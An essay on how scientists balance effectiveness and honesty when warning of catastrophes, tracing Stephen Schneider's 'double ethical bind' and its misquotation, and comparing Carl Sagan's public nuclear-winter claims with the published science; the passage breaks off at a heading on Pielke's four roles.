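# Effectiveness and honesty in warning of catastrophic risk

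## Schneider's double ethical bind

Scientists sometimes warn of disasters that may never happen: a climate far outside its historical range, cold and darkness after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike, and, in recent years, artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Such a warning does little good unless people hear it and act on it. But the evidence about such events is usually uncertain, and newspapers and television have more room for vivid claims than for lists of doubts. Scientists who want to reduce the danger can therefore be tempted to depart from what the evidence supports. The American climatologist Stephen Schneider (1945–2010) called this conflict the "double ethical bind". People have argued over what he meant ever since, partly because many of them read a misquoted version of his words.

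### The summer of 1988

Schneider, then at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, first printed the phrase in an editorial for the journal *Climatic Change*. The United States had just been through a season of heat, drought and forest fires, and by July news magazines and television programmes were blaming the greenhouse effect, the warming that carbon dioxide and other gases cause by trapping heat. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) admitted to some pleasure at the coverage, because he had argued for years that these gases could cause unprecedented climate change by the middle of the 21st century and the public was now listening.

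He disliked how it had come about. Reporters showed dried-up rivers and burning forests, explained the physics with about ten seconds of coloured arrows, and rarely separated what most researchers accepted from what they regarded as speculation. A more immediate cause of the drought in May and June was a displaced jet stream, which was carrying storms up into Canada. Schneider's colleague Kevin Trenberth suspected that unusually cold water in the equatorial Pacific had pushed it there. Schneider wrote that the link between that summer's heat and global warming was gaining credibility simply because people kept asserting it.

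Anyone who had taken one hot summer as proof of global warming could, by the same reasoning, take one cold, wet summer as disproof. Schneider thought a cold, wet 1989 was "by no means a remote possibility", and he feared that it would make the public lose interest and climate scientists lose some of their credibility.

Schneider used the image of loaded dice to explain why a single season proves so little. A region's summer is like one throw of a die with 120 faces, some warm, some cold, some wet and some dry. The greenhouse effect replaces a few cold faces with warm ones. If, to use invented numbers, 40 of the faces are cold and warming removes ten of them, the chance of a cold summer falls from one in three to one in four. Cold summers still come every few years, so nobody can tell from one throw whether the die is loaded. An observer has to watch many throws, and Schneider pointed out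 that waiting has a drawback, since the gases keep accumulating in the meantime.

The dice metaphor takes a while to explain. A twenty-second spot on national television might, by Schneider's figure, reach 50 million Americans, but twenty seconds is only roughly fifty words at an ordinary speaking pace. That is enough time to say that the planet is warming and this is what it will look like, but not to explain the jet stream, the Pacific and the odds as well.

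Schneider described scientists as caught between loyalty to the scientific method, which leads them to state caveats in public, and loyalty to their wish, as people, for a better world. He held that this second loyalty brought two duties, to admit their values openly and then to work to promote them. Promoting concern about the greenhouse effect in the mass media, he wrote, "usually means offering few caveats and uncertainties". He offered no formula for balancing the two loyalties, but he insisted that scientists could not escape the conflict by keeping quiet, because others would then speak in their place and might describe the science badly.

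### The *Discover* interview and its afterlife

A year later Schneider said much the same to the writer Jonathan Schell, in an interview that *Discover* magazine published in October 1989. He said scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with all "the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate, and for that they need public support and a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a double ethical bind that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

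Within weeks, critics were quoting Schneider's statement in shortened form. On the forum Metabunk, deirdre (2015) reproduced a *Detroit News* editorial of 22 November 1989. The newspaper's writers kept the scary scenarios and the balance between effectiveness and honesty, but dropped the promise to tell the whole truth, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the closing hope. They concluded that honesty was apparently no longer the test of a good scientist. Schneider wrote a rebuttal that month, but it had little effect.

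In March 1996 the misquotation got worse. Julian Simon, a University of Maryland economist who had a standing offer to bet that any trend in human welfare would improve, wrote an article called *Resources and Population* for *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. He said that some forecasters of doom knowingly exaggerate, and gave Schneider as his example. The quotation he printed began with a claim Schneider had never made, that scientists "should consider stretching the truth" to win broad support, and it omitted the last sentence of Schneider's original statement.

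In August the newsletter printed Schneider's reply under an editor's note conceding that the quotation was erroneous. Schneider (1996) reprinted the whole *Discover* passage and put the words added in Simon's article in brackets. By his account, Simon told the editor after the issue went to print that the "stretching the truth" sentence was wrong, but still defended the rest as accurate. Schneider found this hard to excuse, because he had told Simon in person, during an Australian television debate the previous November, that the shortened version was out of context. He said that he had been complaining to Schell about sound bites and had campaigned against the idea that ends justify means. He also said that his critics never mentioned the remedies he proposed, which were metaphors that convey both doubt and urgency, and longer writings for those who want the detail. Schneider's defenders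 call the false sentence a fabrication, and it was not in the interview, but the exchange does not show whether Simon made it up or copied it from somebody else.

The misquotation kept spreading after it was corrected. Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, reported that hundreds of publications had repeated some version of the passage, from *The Economist* to a website about taxidermy. John Q (2005), in *Google and the quote doctors*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, traced one shortened version back by its pattern of missing words. The sociologist Frank Furedi had used it in 2005, and the politician Dick Taverne had used it some months earlier. John Q guessed that Taverne took it from *The Economist*, which took it from the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, though Lomborg also printed the full text in a footnote. Few of these writers seem to have looked up the original.

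The oddest case is a 2014 court brief by David Schnare and Jonathan Riches, who were suing for the emails of two University of Arizona climate researchers. It quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider stretching the truth. DeSmog's *David Schnare and Jon Riches Mislead Arizona Court to Harass Climate Science* (2016) is partisan, since the site campaigns against opponents of climate science, but it sets the texts side by side, and the error is plain. The brief's footnote cites Schneider's own 1996 reply, in which he had bracketed those words to show that he never said them. The brief omitted the brackets, so the false words read as part of the quotation, and the closing hope was again missing.

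John Q remarked that Schneider's opponents were doing what they accused him of. They believed he was dangerous and should be exposed, so they removed the qualifications from their best evidence against him.

### Readers whom the full quotation still troubles

Some people still object to Schneider's statement after the missing sentences are restored, and not all of them oppose climate policy. In the comments under John Q's post, Steve LaBonne, a forensic scientist who said he was far from denying global warming, objected that hoping to be honest "really isn't nearly good enough". When he testifies in court, he volunteers the limits of his own results before the other side can bring them up. He would have had no objection if Schneider had said that scientists feel these temptations and must resist them. He said that scientists who cannot talk to a reporter without misleading should not talk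 to reporters. Several readers of ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009), a blog post written to clear Schneider's name, had the same reaction. One of them argued that the public gives weight to what scientists say because it expects them to follow the ethics of science, and has no particular interest in what they want as human beings.

Others in the Crooked Timber thread thought this too strict. A solar physicist posting as Marc described a proposal by some of his colleagues that the Sun contains much less oxygen and neon than astronomers had believed. His journal papers on the question carry all the proper caveats, but he would simply tell a reporter that the new figures are wrong, because that is his conclusion. Andrew Brown, a journalist, attacked the assumption that silence is neutral. He argued that scientists assume a subject they don't understand is complicated, while the public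 assumes everything is fine, so a scientist who stays quiet leaves people with a belief that no scientist would defend.

LaBonne's side has some support in the text. A "balance" between effectiveness and honesty suggests giving up a little of each, and the word was no slip of the tongue, since Schneider had used it in his 1988 editorial, next to a remark about "uneasy trade-offs". His later explanations are also milder than what he told Schell in 1989, when effectiveness meant winning public support. In 1996 he took "being honest" to mean covering every caveat and "being effective" to mean presenting every plausible threat, so that the only obstacle was lack of time. He also told Bunting that the lines about scary scenarios were a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media, and the editorial supports this, because he plainly regretted the coverage he described in it. The fairest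 reading is probably that Schneider was describing a pressure on scientists rather than recommending that they give in to it, and that he declined to say how far they may do so.

The climate scientist Judith Curry disputes how general the problem is. In *Stephen Schneider and the "Double Ethical Bind" of Climate Change Communication* (2011), she argues that the bind arises when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they discuss their latest findings with the press. Schneider partly agreed, since one side of his bind is the wish to change something. But Marc had no policy at stake in the Sun's oxygen, and he would drop the caveats anyway. Although any short answer leaves things out, a scientist who wants to influence people has a reason to consistently leave out the doubts that would weaken the case.

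### Effectiveness, honesty and five ways of falling short

People disagree about the bind partly because they use the word "honest" differently. In everyday use, an honest person is one who does not lie. By Schneider's stricter standard, a warning is honest to the extent that the speaker tells the whole truth as she understands it, including the doubts and limits that bear on it. Nobody can fully meet that standard in twenty seconds, and the bind only makes sense with this meaning. A warning is effective to the extent that people hear it in time and do something that reduces the danger. Making the speaker famous or causing alarm without such action doesn't make a warning effective.

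A speaker can fall short of full honesty in at least five ways, some much more serious than others. Suppose an engineer has run ten simulations of how an old dam will hold up over the next thirty years. The dam holds in eight, leaks badly in one and bursts in one. She has poor data on the rock underneath, and about half of her colleagues share her concern.

- False statement: "The dam burst in most of my simulations."
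- Omission, which leaves out a doubt or limit she knows of: "My simulations show that the dam could burst", with nothing about the rock.
- Worst-case selection, which presents the most severe modelled outcome as if it were typical: "What we are facing is water over the rooftops."
- Overstated agreement: "Engineers agree that this dam is dangerous."
- Policy advice passed off as science: "The data show that we must demolish the dam", when the town could also reinforce it or move people away, and the choice depends on money and on how much risk the residents will accept.

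Of the items on this list, the *Discover* passage is about omission, and its "scary scenarios" come close to worst-case selection. Simon's added words made the passage seem to permit false statements, which the original does not, and this is why the misquotation did so much more damage than an ordinary trimming. Schneider objected to some of the other items. He complained to Bunting that groups like Greenpeace "very often grab the worst case", and in his reply to Simon he urged scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice of values.

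### Why catastrophes are a hard case

Most experts who give warnings can check them against a record. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet, and so can her critics. Nobody has such a count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Climate records are long, but Schneider noted in 1988 that the old odds hold only while the causes of past weather stay the same, and he was arguing that they were changing. For nuclear winter, which he also modelled, there is no record. The numbers in such warnings rest partly on judgement, and Schneider came to think that scientists should say openly which of their probabilities are subjective in this way. The audience has little besides the speaker's word to go on, so it is harder than with a weather forecast for others to catch an exaggeration or supply a missing doubt.

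Even afterwards, the outcome may not show whether a warning was justified, because if people act and the disaster does not come, the result looks just like a false alarm. Simon's article reports a version of this problem that Bob Park put to him. Park said that people who predict doom often add "if we don't take steps to prevent it", so perhaps their warnings helped to bring about the better environment that Simon was celebrating. Simon answered that those who warn of real trouble do help, and that he would not criticise even a mistaken warning unless the speaker was dishonest or wilfully ignorant. But he knew of no evidence that false warnings do good on balance. His answer is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody can tell afterwards which trouble was real.

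Readers of ClimateSight argued over such a case, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, was Schneider's colleague and joined him in taking up Simon's bet. One reader said that he had dropped out of school in alarm and thought of emigrating, and had distrusted environmental forecasts since. Another replied that new wheat varieties and other changes in farming had prevented the famine by multiplying the world's grain, and that bans on pesticides such as DDT, won by environmental campaigners, had prevented other disasters that Ehrlich foresaw. People did act on the warnings about DDT, so that defence is possible there. It fails for the famine, because Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". If he had written "unless we act", nobody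 could say with confidence today whether he was wrong.

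## What Sagan told the public about nuclear winter, and what the science supported

Ehrlich appeared again in 1983, this time beside the astronomer Carl Sagan (1934–1996), in what became the best-known case of Schneider's bind. Sagan was famous in the United States for his television series *Cosmos*. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze the land for months, and he wanted the public and governments to take notice. That autumn and winter he presented the same results in a Sunday newspaper supplement, a scientific journal and a foreign-policy journal. The three versions differ in which doubts he shared with readers.

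### How burning cities could cool the land

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and burning buildings, fuel and plastics give off black, sooty smoke. Hot air carries the smoke upward, and sunlight then warms the soot, which may lift it further. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that gets that high can stay for years and spread around the globe. It absorbs sunlight but lets through much of the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat, so the upper air warms while the surface cools. Continental interiors cool most, because the oceans store heat and keep the coasts milder. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the literature in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* and found large uncertainties at every step, about which targets the bombs hit, how much there is to burn, how much of it turns to soot, and how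 high the soot goes.

### The public hears first

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. A dust storm covered the planet when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971, and Sagan and his colleagues measured how the dust warmed the air and cooled the ground. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would fill the air with smoke after a nuclear war. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, usually called TTAPS after their initials, then ran computer models of several dozen possible wars. In April 1983 almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review the results.

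Sagan announced the nuclear winter findings on Sunday 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a supplement with a circulation of at least 10 million (Sagan 1983, in *Nuclear Winter*). A conference opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. The United States had just invaded Grenada. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the invasion helped the story rather than crowding it out, because the military had kept reporters away from the fighting and they came home short of news.

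*Nuclear Winter*, the scientific paper by Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), came out in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article. A companion paper by Ehrlich and 19 others, including Sagan, covered the effects on living things. Sagan wrote about the consequences for policy in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, in an article he finished while both papers were in press. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, *Science* had accepted *Nuclear Winter* before Sagan went public, so referees had already reviewed the work he announced. But until it came out, scientists who had missed the Cambridge meeting had no published paper to check against what millions of people had read.

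### Minus 25 degrees, even in summer

The group's baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons, a megaton being the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that in this case land temperatures, except near the coast, fell to minus 25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, "even for a summer war". Minus 25 °C was the lowest temperature, and he did not claim that it lasted for months.

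In its abstract, the *Science* paper *Nuclear winter* called its results "necessarily imprecise" and said that land temperatures could reach minus 15 to minus 25 °C in many wars of several thousand megatons. In *Parade*, Sagan gave readers the cold end of that range. Scouras and colleagues give about minus 20 °C for the baseline case, a month after the war.

Sagan and his colleagues used a one-dimensional model, which calculated how smoke and heat moved vertically through the air but not how they spread across the globe. It also had no seasons, because it used annual averages of sunlight and temperature. The remark about a summer war therefore seems to have been an inference from the size of the temperature drop. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, which Schneider published with Curt Covey and Starley Thompson in March 1984, soon gave it some support.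 In their three-dimensional model, when a thick layer of smoke was held in place for one to three weeks, the interiors of continents could drop well below freezing within days, whatever the season.

*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) gave readers of *Foreign Affairs* much more detail. It explained that the model was one-dimensional and reported a preliminary estimate that moving air might moderate the cold by some 30 per cent, for example to a drop of 30 °C instead of 40. Sagan then ignored this correction for the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also ignored an effect that could have made the cold last longer, so he did not discard only what weakened his case. Still, a safety margin that makes sense in designing a bridge makes a forecast less accurate, and readers who miss the sentence about it cannot know it is there.

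In *Parade*, Sagan mentioned that winds would thin the clouds over the north, but he left out the 30 per cent figure and did not describe the model's limits. In the terms of the dam example, this was omission. He also came close to worst-case selection by choosing minus 25 from the published range.

### A war of 100 megatons

Sagan called it "perhaps the greatest surprise" that even small nuclear wars could have devastating effects on the climate. In his example, 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the world's arsenals, explode in small bursts over cities, and the smoke causes cold and dark "almost as severe" as in the baseline war.

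At the start of the same article Sagan had written that a typical strategic warhead yields about 2 megatons, so an attentive reader would picture the 100 megatons as fifty bombs. The group had modelled 1,000 warheads of 0.1 megaton each, which set fire to the centres of 100 major cities. Sagan gave the number of warheads in *Foreign Affairs*, where a table note also stated the assumption that 3.3 per cent of what burned in the city centres rose as smoke, against 1.1 per cent in the baseline war. The cold was also shorter than in the baseline war, because the temperature returned to within a degree of normal inside the 300 days plotted, which it did not do in the baseline case.

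Brian Martin, a social scientist in Australia, examined these assumptions in *Nuclear winter* (Martin 1988), a study of the dispute. He argued that any militarily realistic 100-megaton attack would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. He found that people often misread the 100-megaton case as 100 bombs on 100 cities.

Sagan did tell *Parade*'s readers that the bombs were small and fell only on cities, and those conditions matter a great deal. The international scientific committee SCOPE later concluded that the effects of the smoke depend more on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres than on any other assumption about the war. So he was right that a war with a small total yield could be dangerous. But he selected an unusual, worst-case attack and made it look small by giving its size in megatons and leaving out that it used a thousand warheads.

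### Extinction and agreement

Sagan wrote in *Parade* that there "seems to be a real possibility" of human extinction. Turco and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that survivors of the war and other species could face "a serious threat" from long exposure to cold, darkness and fallout. *Smithsonian* magazine quotes that sentence and, after an ellipsis, another saying that the possibility of extinction "cannot be excluded", as if both came from the same paper. Sagan's quotation of the second sentence in *Foreign Affairs* shows that it comes from Ehrlich's companion paper.

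Ehrlich's group assumed a "severe" war of 10,000 megatons, twice the size of the baseline, in which daylight over the Northern Hemisphere falls to about a thousandth of normal. They also applied the model's land temperatures to the whole globe. Martin noted that they raised extinction only in their summary and conclusion and never explained exactly how everyone would die. He suggested that people might survive in Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep. One possible refuge does not rule out extinction, but the biologists had not discussed any. The clearest example of worst-case selection in Sagan's *Parade* article is that he linked the biologists' fears to "the nuclear winter that these calculations describe" after pages about the 5,000-megaton war. His readers could not know that the biologists had assumed a much worse case.

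Sagan's claim that scientists agreed is harder to judge. He wrote that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had carefully scrutinised the results and that the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon", with some details still in dispute. Scientists did scrutinise the work, and Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller who had commented on it, told Martin that after receiving comments the authors corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke. They also cut the baseline war from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted cold stayed the same.

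But scientists who check a calculation don't necessarily endorse its result. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan wrote that a special panel of the National Academy of Sciences, whose study was not yet published, had reached "similar conclusions". A National Academies committee, apparently the same panel, later agreed that severe long-term effects could occur and that planners should take them into account, but it declined to endorse "any specific quantitative conclusions". Most experts who had looked at the question probably accepted that the danger was serious, but Sagan overstated the agreement when he described the shared conclusion as subfreezing temperatures in a radioactive gloom "lasting for months or longer".

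### The doubts that Sagan printed

Sagan gave *Parade*'s readers some warning that the group might be wrong. He told them that nobody knew how many megatons a real war would involve, that the oceans would not freeze, and that a major ice age would probably not follow. He also wrote that scientists could study nuclear war only in theory, that "conceivably, we have left something important out of our analysis", and that the effects might therefore be more modest than calculated.

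After this admission, Sagan argued that further bad surprises were more likely than good ones, because scientists had repeatedly underestimated the effects of nuclear weapons and had been surprised by fallout, damage to satellites and the threat to the ozone layer. With billions of lives at stake, he wrote, it was unclear whether caution meant assuming a better outcome or a worse one. Readers can weigh that argument because he made it openly. He had less excuse for leaving out the one-dimensional model, the missing seasons and the thousand warheads, which readers could not have guessed. In *Foreign Affairs* he stressed both the need for evidence and the danger more strongly. He opened with the principle that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others, and later wrote that it was wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small".

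### The threshold and the arms race

Sagan also told *Parade*'s readers, without qualification, that the threshold for a nuclear winter was "very low". He based his policy recommendations on this claim. In *Foreign Affairs* he put the threshold "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers together had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

Sagan argued that while the world's arsenals stayed above the threshold, a malfunction, a miscalculation or a mad leader could set off a climatic catastrophe, and that below it none of them could. He reasoned that a first strike would need two or three warheads for each missile silo, airfield and command post, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all. The attacker would therefore be near or over the threshold and might freeze its own population even if the other side never fired back. Missile defences would not help, he argued, because even on an optimistic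 estimate 5 to 30 per cent of the warheads would get through, enough to cause the catastrophe. He concluded that the world should cut its arsenals by more than 90 per cent, and he thought that about a thousand warheads would still deter an attack.

Sagan called the need for such cuts an "apparently inescapable conclusion", which sounds like policy advice passed off as science, though the article as a whole is fairer than that phrase. He considered other responses, such as small warheads that burrow underground before exploding and treaties against targeting cities, and explained why he thought them inadequate. He also made clear that it was his own judgement that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of hundreds of millions, since it would prevent every future generation from existing. At the Washington conference he found it harder to separate science from policy. When the campaigner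 Ralph Nader asked whether a first strike would be suicidal, Sagan declined to discuss policy at length, but then answered that "Nation A", after an effective strike on "Nation B", would very probably have "committed suicide".

Martin argued that the wars chosen for the study differed enormously in megatons but produced fairly similar amounts of smoke, which made the outcome look less sensitive to the kind of war than it was. Later researchers, including Schneider and Thompson, discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. If the cooling increases gradually with the number of burning cities, no particular number of warheads separates a safe world from an unsafe one, though fewer are still better. Sagan had admitted in *Foreign Affairs* that the boundaries were uncertain, but his readers in *Parade* were left to take the "very low" threshold as a finding.

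The evidence that the warning changed policy is weak. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan at their 1988 meeting that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev also seem to have used nuclear winter to influence his disarmament proposals. But Gorbachev's remark does not show that he would have kept his missiles without the warning, and the US Department of Defense had already complained in 1985 that Moscow was using the subject for propaganda. The Department concluded that nuclear winter only strengthened the case for the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. Martin found that the Australian government reasoned similarly and used nuclear winter to defend its alliance with the United States.

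### The critics, and what they were quoted as saying

Critics soon attacked both the science and the campaign. Some argued that soot would clump together, that rain would remove more of it, and that the smoke would have gaps in the first weeks. Others pointed out that volcanoes had put vast amounts of dust into the air without comparable harm, and the theory's proponents replied that soot absorbs far more sunlight than volcanic dust. In 1984 the physicist S. Fred Singer asked in the journal *Nature* whether nuclear winter was real. Martin traced much of the quarrel to a disagreement about what the proponents had to prove. TTAPS and Ehrlich's group thought it enough to show that the worst cases might happen. Critics such as George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel wanted the most likely outcome, and by that standard every remaining uncertainty counted against the theory. Sagan had thanked Rathjens,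 among many others, for discussing or reviewing a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* article.

Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the harshest attack, in *The National Interest*, and then in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1986. He called the study "worst-case analysis run amok" and charged that the authors had chosen assumptions to get the result they wanted, avoided peer review and advertised conjecture as fact. He supported this with scornful remarks from eminent scientists. Martin wrote to the people quoted to ask whether the remarks were accurate:

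- The physicist Freeman Dyson, supposed to have called the study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", replied that he did not believe he had said it but could not prove that.
- Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was exactly right.
- Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug".
- Victor Weisskopf did not recall saying that the science was "terrible". He thought he might have said "unreliable", and he considered nuclear winter unproved but plausible.

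Seitz had also quoted a Soviet scientist, through the physicist Kosta Tsipis, as telling the modellers that they were "playing with toys". TTAPS replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that nobody had made the remark and that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". But in a memo of January 1987, Tsipis wrote that he had told Seitz about a Russian scientist who objected to climate models that ignored how the war itself would disturb the atmosphere. Tsipis said they had been discussing the one-dimensional model, and he believed Seitz had applied the objection to three-dimensional models as well. Seitz denied confusing the two and said the conversation was on record. Tsipis and Sagan agreed that the difference was too hard to explain to newspaper readers, so Sagan would say only that Tsipis denied discussing the three-dimensional model. The printed letter left out that qualification, apparently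 for brevity. By Tsipis's own account this made the letter false, and it was less honest than anything in *Parade*.

The authors defended the peer review their work had received, cited other studies that supported them, and attacked Seitz personally. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz had worked for an investment firm, but as its director of technology assessment, and that he had published peer-reviewed work.

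The critics had political interests as well. Seitz favoured maintaining American military strength against the Soviet Union. Edward Teller, who argued that Sagan and his colleagues exaggerated, promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for shooting down missiles from space. If Sagan was right, even an effective missile defence might not save the country it protected. In their book *Merchants of Doubt*, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the plan's supporters "decided to attack the messenger" and then turned on science generally. In 1984 a group of physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance criticism of the plan with favourable opinions and later used the same methods on climate change.

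This explains much of the ferocity, but it does not answer the technical objections. Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons as strongly as Teller wanted missile defences, so if motive discredits one, it discredits both. The criticism that changed the prediction most came from Schneider and Thompson, who had helped develop the theory.

### From winter to autumn

In the summer of 1986 Thompson and Schneider published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had set out his threshold. Because better models predicted milder cooling, Thompson and Schneider concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely effect. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review by the five TTAPS authors, gave figures for the milder cooling. For the most likely amounts of soot from a full-scale war, three-dimensional models showed midsummer land temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes falling by 10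 to 20 °C on average, with local drops of up to 35 °C and summer freezing in some regions. In *Foreign Affairs* Sagan had given a drop of 40 °C as his example, or 30 °C with the correction that he set aside. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different areas and seasons, but the estimated average cooling had clearly shrunk a great deal.

Schneider and Thompson reasonably resisted the suggestion that they had refuted nuclear winter. Sagan had reported in *Foreign Affairs* an estimate that a fall of 12 to 15 °C would by itself end wheat and corn growing in the United States. If that is roughly right, a nuclear autumn would still bring famine, both in the countries at war and in those far from the fighting. Sagan could have made most of his case with the milder figures, though they would have been less striking.

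Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. The first of these studies showed land cooling by one to two degrees for years. Turco and Toon returned to the subject with the climatologist Alan Robock in Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, which covers attacks with as few as fifty 15-kiloton bombs, less than one megaton in all. Scouras and colleagues also describe a 2008 simulation of a large war between the superpowers, in which temperatures fell by 7 to 8 °C, far less than predicted in 1983, but were still 4 °C below normal after a decade.

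In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same India–Pakistan war with the same climate model as an earlier group and found no nuclear winter. Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a fire unlike those in a densely populated city. The two sides disagree mainly about how much there is to burn and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm that drives soot into the stratosphere. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found stronger cooling than the Los Alamos team had, but it didn't last as long as the cooling the earlier group had found.

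A committee of the US National Academies took up the question again in a 2025 report. Its task was to review the whole sequence from weapons and fires to climate models, including gaps in the data and modellers' assumptions. In the part that Energy Skeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* reprints, the committee wrote that smoke from the fires could reach the stratosphere, circle the globe for years and cool the surface enough to disrupt food production. It added that nobody had yet quantified the effects on ecosystems or on food, medical and transport systems.

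## Campaigner or honest broker: two views of a scientist's role

Sagan acted as a campaigner on nuclear winter, using his standing as a scientist to press the public and governments to reduce the danger. Some scientists think that anyone who discovers such a danger ought to do the same. Others think a scientist should explain the danger and the possible responses, and leave the choice to voters and their governments. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gave this second role its best-known name, "honest broker", in 2007.

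### The case for campaigning

Scientists usually wait for strong evidence before claiming an effect, because a false claim misleads everyone who builds on it, while a true claim that arrives a few years late usually does little harm. Sagan doubted that this habit suits a subject in which delay can kill people, and he asked *Parade*'s readers where "conservatism" lies with billions of lives at stake. He pointed to the Bravo test of 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers expected, the wind shifted at the last minute, and radioactive fallout came down on Rongelap, more than 200 kilometres away. Most of the children there later developed thyroid nodules and lesions.

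Other campaigners start from a duty to warn. In *Academic activism and the climate crisis*, the philosopher Thomas Fossen (2025) discusses the historian Naomi Oreskes's view that scientists are sentinels, who must warn society of problems that ordinary people cannot discover for themselves. Her example is the ozone layer, which industrial gases called CFCs were destroying. Some colleagues urged the scientists who discovered this to refrain from advocacy. Oreskes argues that if the scientists had followed this advice, it would now be highly dangerous to go outside.

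Many climate scientists feel the same duty. *Advocacy* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025) draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain in 2018. One compared silence about climate change to a doctor not telling a patient about a cancer. Others said that the public had paid for their research and was owed an account of it. Schneider extended his earlier argument against silence at a Stanford seminar in 2001 (Stanford News Service, *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy*). He argued that climate policy depends on predictions, and that nobody would have objective data on the year 2100 for another 99 years, so scientists who stay silent also leave the judgement calls to people who know less.

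Much of this reasoning fits a simple rule. A warning is worth giving when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss that the warning would avert, and C is the cost of giving the warning, including needless fear and the money that people spend on precautions.

Suppose an engineer judges that a dam has a one in 100 chance of bursting in the next thirty years. A flood would cost the town below $500 million, counting both lives and houses in money, and a warning would cost it $2 million in surveys, lost house sales and worry. The expected loss from a flood, p × L, is $5 million, so she should warn the town even though the dam will probably hold. A warning would be worthwhile at any probability above one in 250. If a hundred engineers gave such warnings about a hundred such dams, roughly 99 would be false alarms, yet all hundred would have been worth giving. Thirty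 years without a flood therefore wouldn't prove that a campaigner was wrong to give the warning.

For the largest disasters, the loss L becomes enormous. Sagan estimated in *Foreign Affairs* that extinction would prevent 500 trillion people from being born, assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about 100 years and a typical span of ten million years for a successful species. By that measure, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

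### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The engineer's answer depends on p, which she may not know. If she has poor data on the rock, her honest estimate of p might run from one in 50 to one in 1,000. The expected loss would then range from $10 million, five times the cost of the warning, down to $500,000, a quarter of the cost. For nuclear winter, there is no record of past cases that could narrow such a range.

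The value of p still matters when 500 trillion lives are at stake. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them would amount to 500,000 expected deaths, so if the size of the loss were enough to justify a campaign, almost any story about extinction would deserve one, however flimsy. The size of the loss doesn't favour one policy over another either. A defender of nuclear deterrence can argue that deep cuts would make war slightly more likely, and count the same 500 trillion people on his side. The choice depends on which policy lowers p, and L doesn't help determine that. Sagan seems to have seen part of the problem, since his advice to contemplate the worst applied less to extremely small probabilities.

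A warning may also fail to avert the loss. If the town has only a one in four chance of acting on the engineer's warning, the expected saving falls from $5 million to $1.25 million, and the warning costs more than it is worth. She could raise the expected saving again by announcing that the dam will burst, because a frightened town may be more likely to act. The formula counts nothing against this except the consequences if the residents find out. But the rule justified a warning about a risk of one in 100, and residents who hear that figure can decide for themselves whether $2 million is worth paying, which they cannot do if she inflates it.

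Finally, C grows if repeated warnings make people stop listening. If ten dams each have a one in 100 chance of bursting, the chance that all ten hold is about 90 per cent. After ten warnings and no flood, the residents below an eleventh dam may ignore a warning, even if that dam is about to burst. An engineer who considers only her own dam leaves this effect out. Its size in practice is disputed, and the formula can't settle it.

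### Pielke's four roles

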